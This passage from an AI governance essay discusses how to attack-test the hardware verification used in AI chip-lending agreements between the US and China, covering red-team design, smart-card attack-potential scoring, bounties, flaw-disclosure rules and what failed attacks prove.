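Much of the uncertainty in these figures comes from a lack of testing. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists several parts of verification as not on track, including the security of recomputation servers, physical security and audits. Attack tests of recomputation haven't started. The company wants to install a complete system in a working data centre within 18 months and pay a competent team to break it. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has an interest in the project, but its proposed standard is sensible. It would count a pilot as "attacked" only after outsiders had tested the whole system on operating hardware with live workloads.

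Researchers can begin before a treaty exists. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports growing interest in small demonstrations of network taps and secure verification clusters. Engineers could build these from parts already on sale, and the results could still be close to representative of what a treaty needs.

A good test would give the attacking team the design documents. Without them, the test would mostly measure how long the team takes to work out the design, which a state could do by taking devices apart or by spying. The team also needs enough samples to ruin some. A few should have their outer defences switched off, so that the team can study the inner defences without spending months getting through the enclosure.

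Each country should choose the team that tests the protections it relies on. Suppose an American team tests an enclave that will protect Chinese weights in an American data centre. If the team finds a way in, its government would have a strong incentive to report that the enclave held. A Chinese team, or an independent one that China trusts, would have an incentive to disclose the flaw. The lender should choose the team that tests the limits on GPUs in China.

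The teams should report whether they succeeded, how many months they needed, how many devices they ruined and whether the alarms went off. The last three would provide estimates of *F*, *c* and *p*.

### How smart-card laboratories rate attacks

Smart cards, such as bank cards, have a more established testing system. Their makers also have to assume that an attacker can take the device home. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, laboratories attack a card and score each successful method by its "attack potential". The score depends on the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and number of samples that the attack requires. Laboratories give one score for developing the attack and another for repeating it, then add the two.

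Suppose experts take more than a month to develop an attack using public information and standard equipment, and a proficient technician can then repeat it in under an hour. In a widely used version of the scoring table, developing the attack scores 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. Repeating it scores nothing for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment. The total is 15, and a card that can be broken by an attack with that score is too weak to earn even the lowest rating. To earn the highest, a card must resist every attack that scores below 31.

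The two parts of the score roughly correspond to the fixed cost and the cost per device, so the method would suit a box for the loan. But its longest time category is "more than one month" and its largest sample category is "more than 100", while a host might have several years and 10,000 GPUs, so a state could still break a card with the highest rating. The two countries would need to add categories for years of work, large teams and thousands of samples.

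They would also have to test the enclosure, cooling system and software together, because a certificate for the chip gives little assurance if the server exposes the chip's secrets elsewhere.

### Bounties and disclosure

Public bounties would attract researchers whom neither government would think to hire. A bounty's value depends on the size of the reward and on who can get a device. If nobody claims a $10 million prize, probably no researcher who knew of a working attack was willing to reveal it for that price. But in the example, the weights are worth $500 million to a thief, who could offer a researcher far more than the prize. Lending sealed samples to universities would help, because few independent researchers could afford to destroy several GPU servers.

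The countries also need rules for what happens after someone finds a flaw. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh secrecy against safety when deciding whether to disclose a flaw. Soghoian argues that this process is biased. A rival has even less reason to rely on such a process, because only one of the two countries controls it.

An agreement could require anyone who finds a flaw in the box to report it to a joint technical body within, say, 30 days. The finder would immediately deposit a dated hash of the report, which would prove that it knew of the flaw by that date without revealing the details. The affected machines would stop handling secrets until engineers had repaired them.

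This rule would work best for flaws that endanger both countries, such as those a criminal group or a third state could exploit. Neither country could be sure that the other was reporting flaws that helped only itself. The reporting country would also have to name the affected devices. The American agencies' statement of December 2 was too vague for a borrower to know which machines to switch off.

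IFP recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Rules for reporting flaws might be a modest first step, since the countries could agree on them before lending any chips.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the device can fail under the test conditions. A method that succeeds when a team is undisturbed in a laboratory might not work at a guarded site. A failed attack proves less, because the team may have lacked time, skill or luck.

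Suppose a lender believes there is an 80 percent chance that a box has a flaw a state could exploit. Three independent teams attack the box, and each has a 50 percent chance of finding such a flaw if there is one. If all three fail, the chance that the flaw exists falls to

0.8 × 0.5³ / (0.8 × 0.5³ + 0.2) = 33%.

The result depends on how good the teams are. If each had only a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, three failures would lower the lender's estimate only from 80 to 74 percent. If all three used the same methods and would therefore succeed or fail together, their failures would count as one, and with a 50 percent chance of success the estimate would be 67 percent. The lender would therefore learn more by hiring a team with different skills than by asking the same people to try again.

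Mathematical proof can cover cases that testers never try. At the AViD workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification could remove flaws from both software and hardware. But a proof covers only the behaviour that its writers have described, so proving that a program never releases a key doesn't rule out someone reading the key with a probe.

Failed attacks on the deployed machines are also hard to interpret. If a sensor detects the borrower drilling into an enclosure, the lender learns that the sensor works against that drill and that the borrower was willing to cheat, but learns nothing about attacks that set off no alarm. Years without an alarm could mean that nobody tried or that somebody succeeded without being detected. Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by removing random machines for examination and by staging their own attacks without warning the people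 who watch the alarms.
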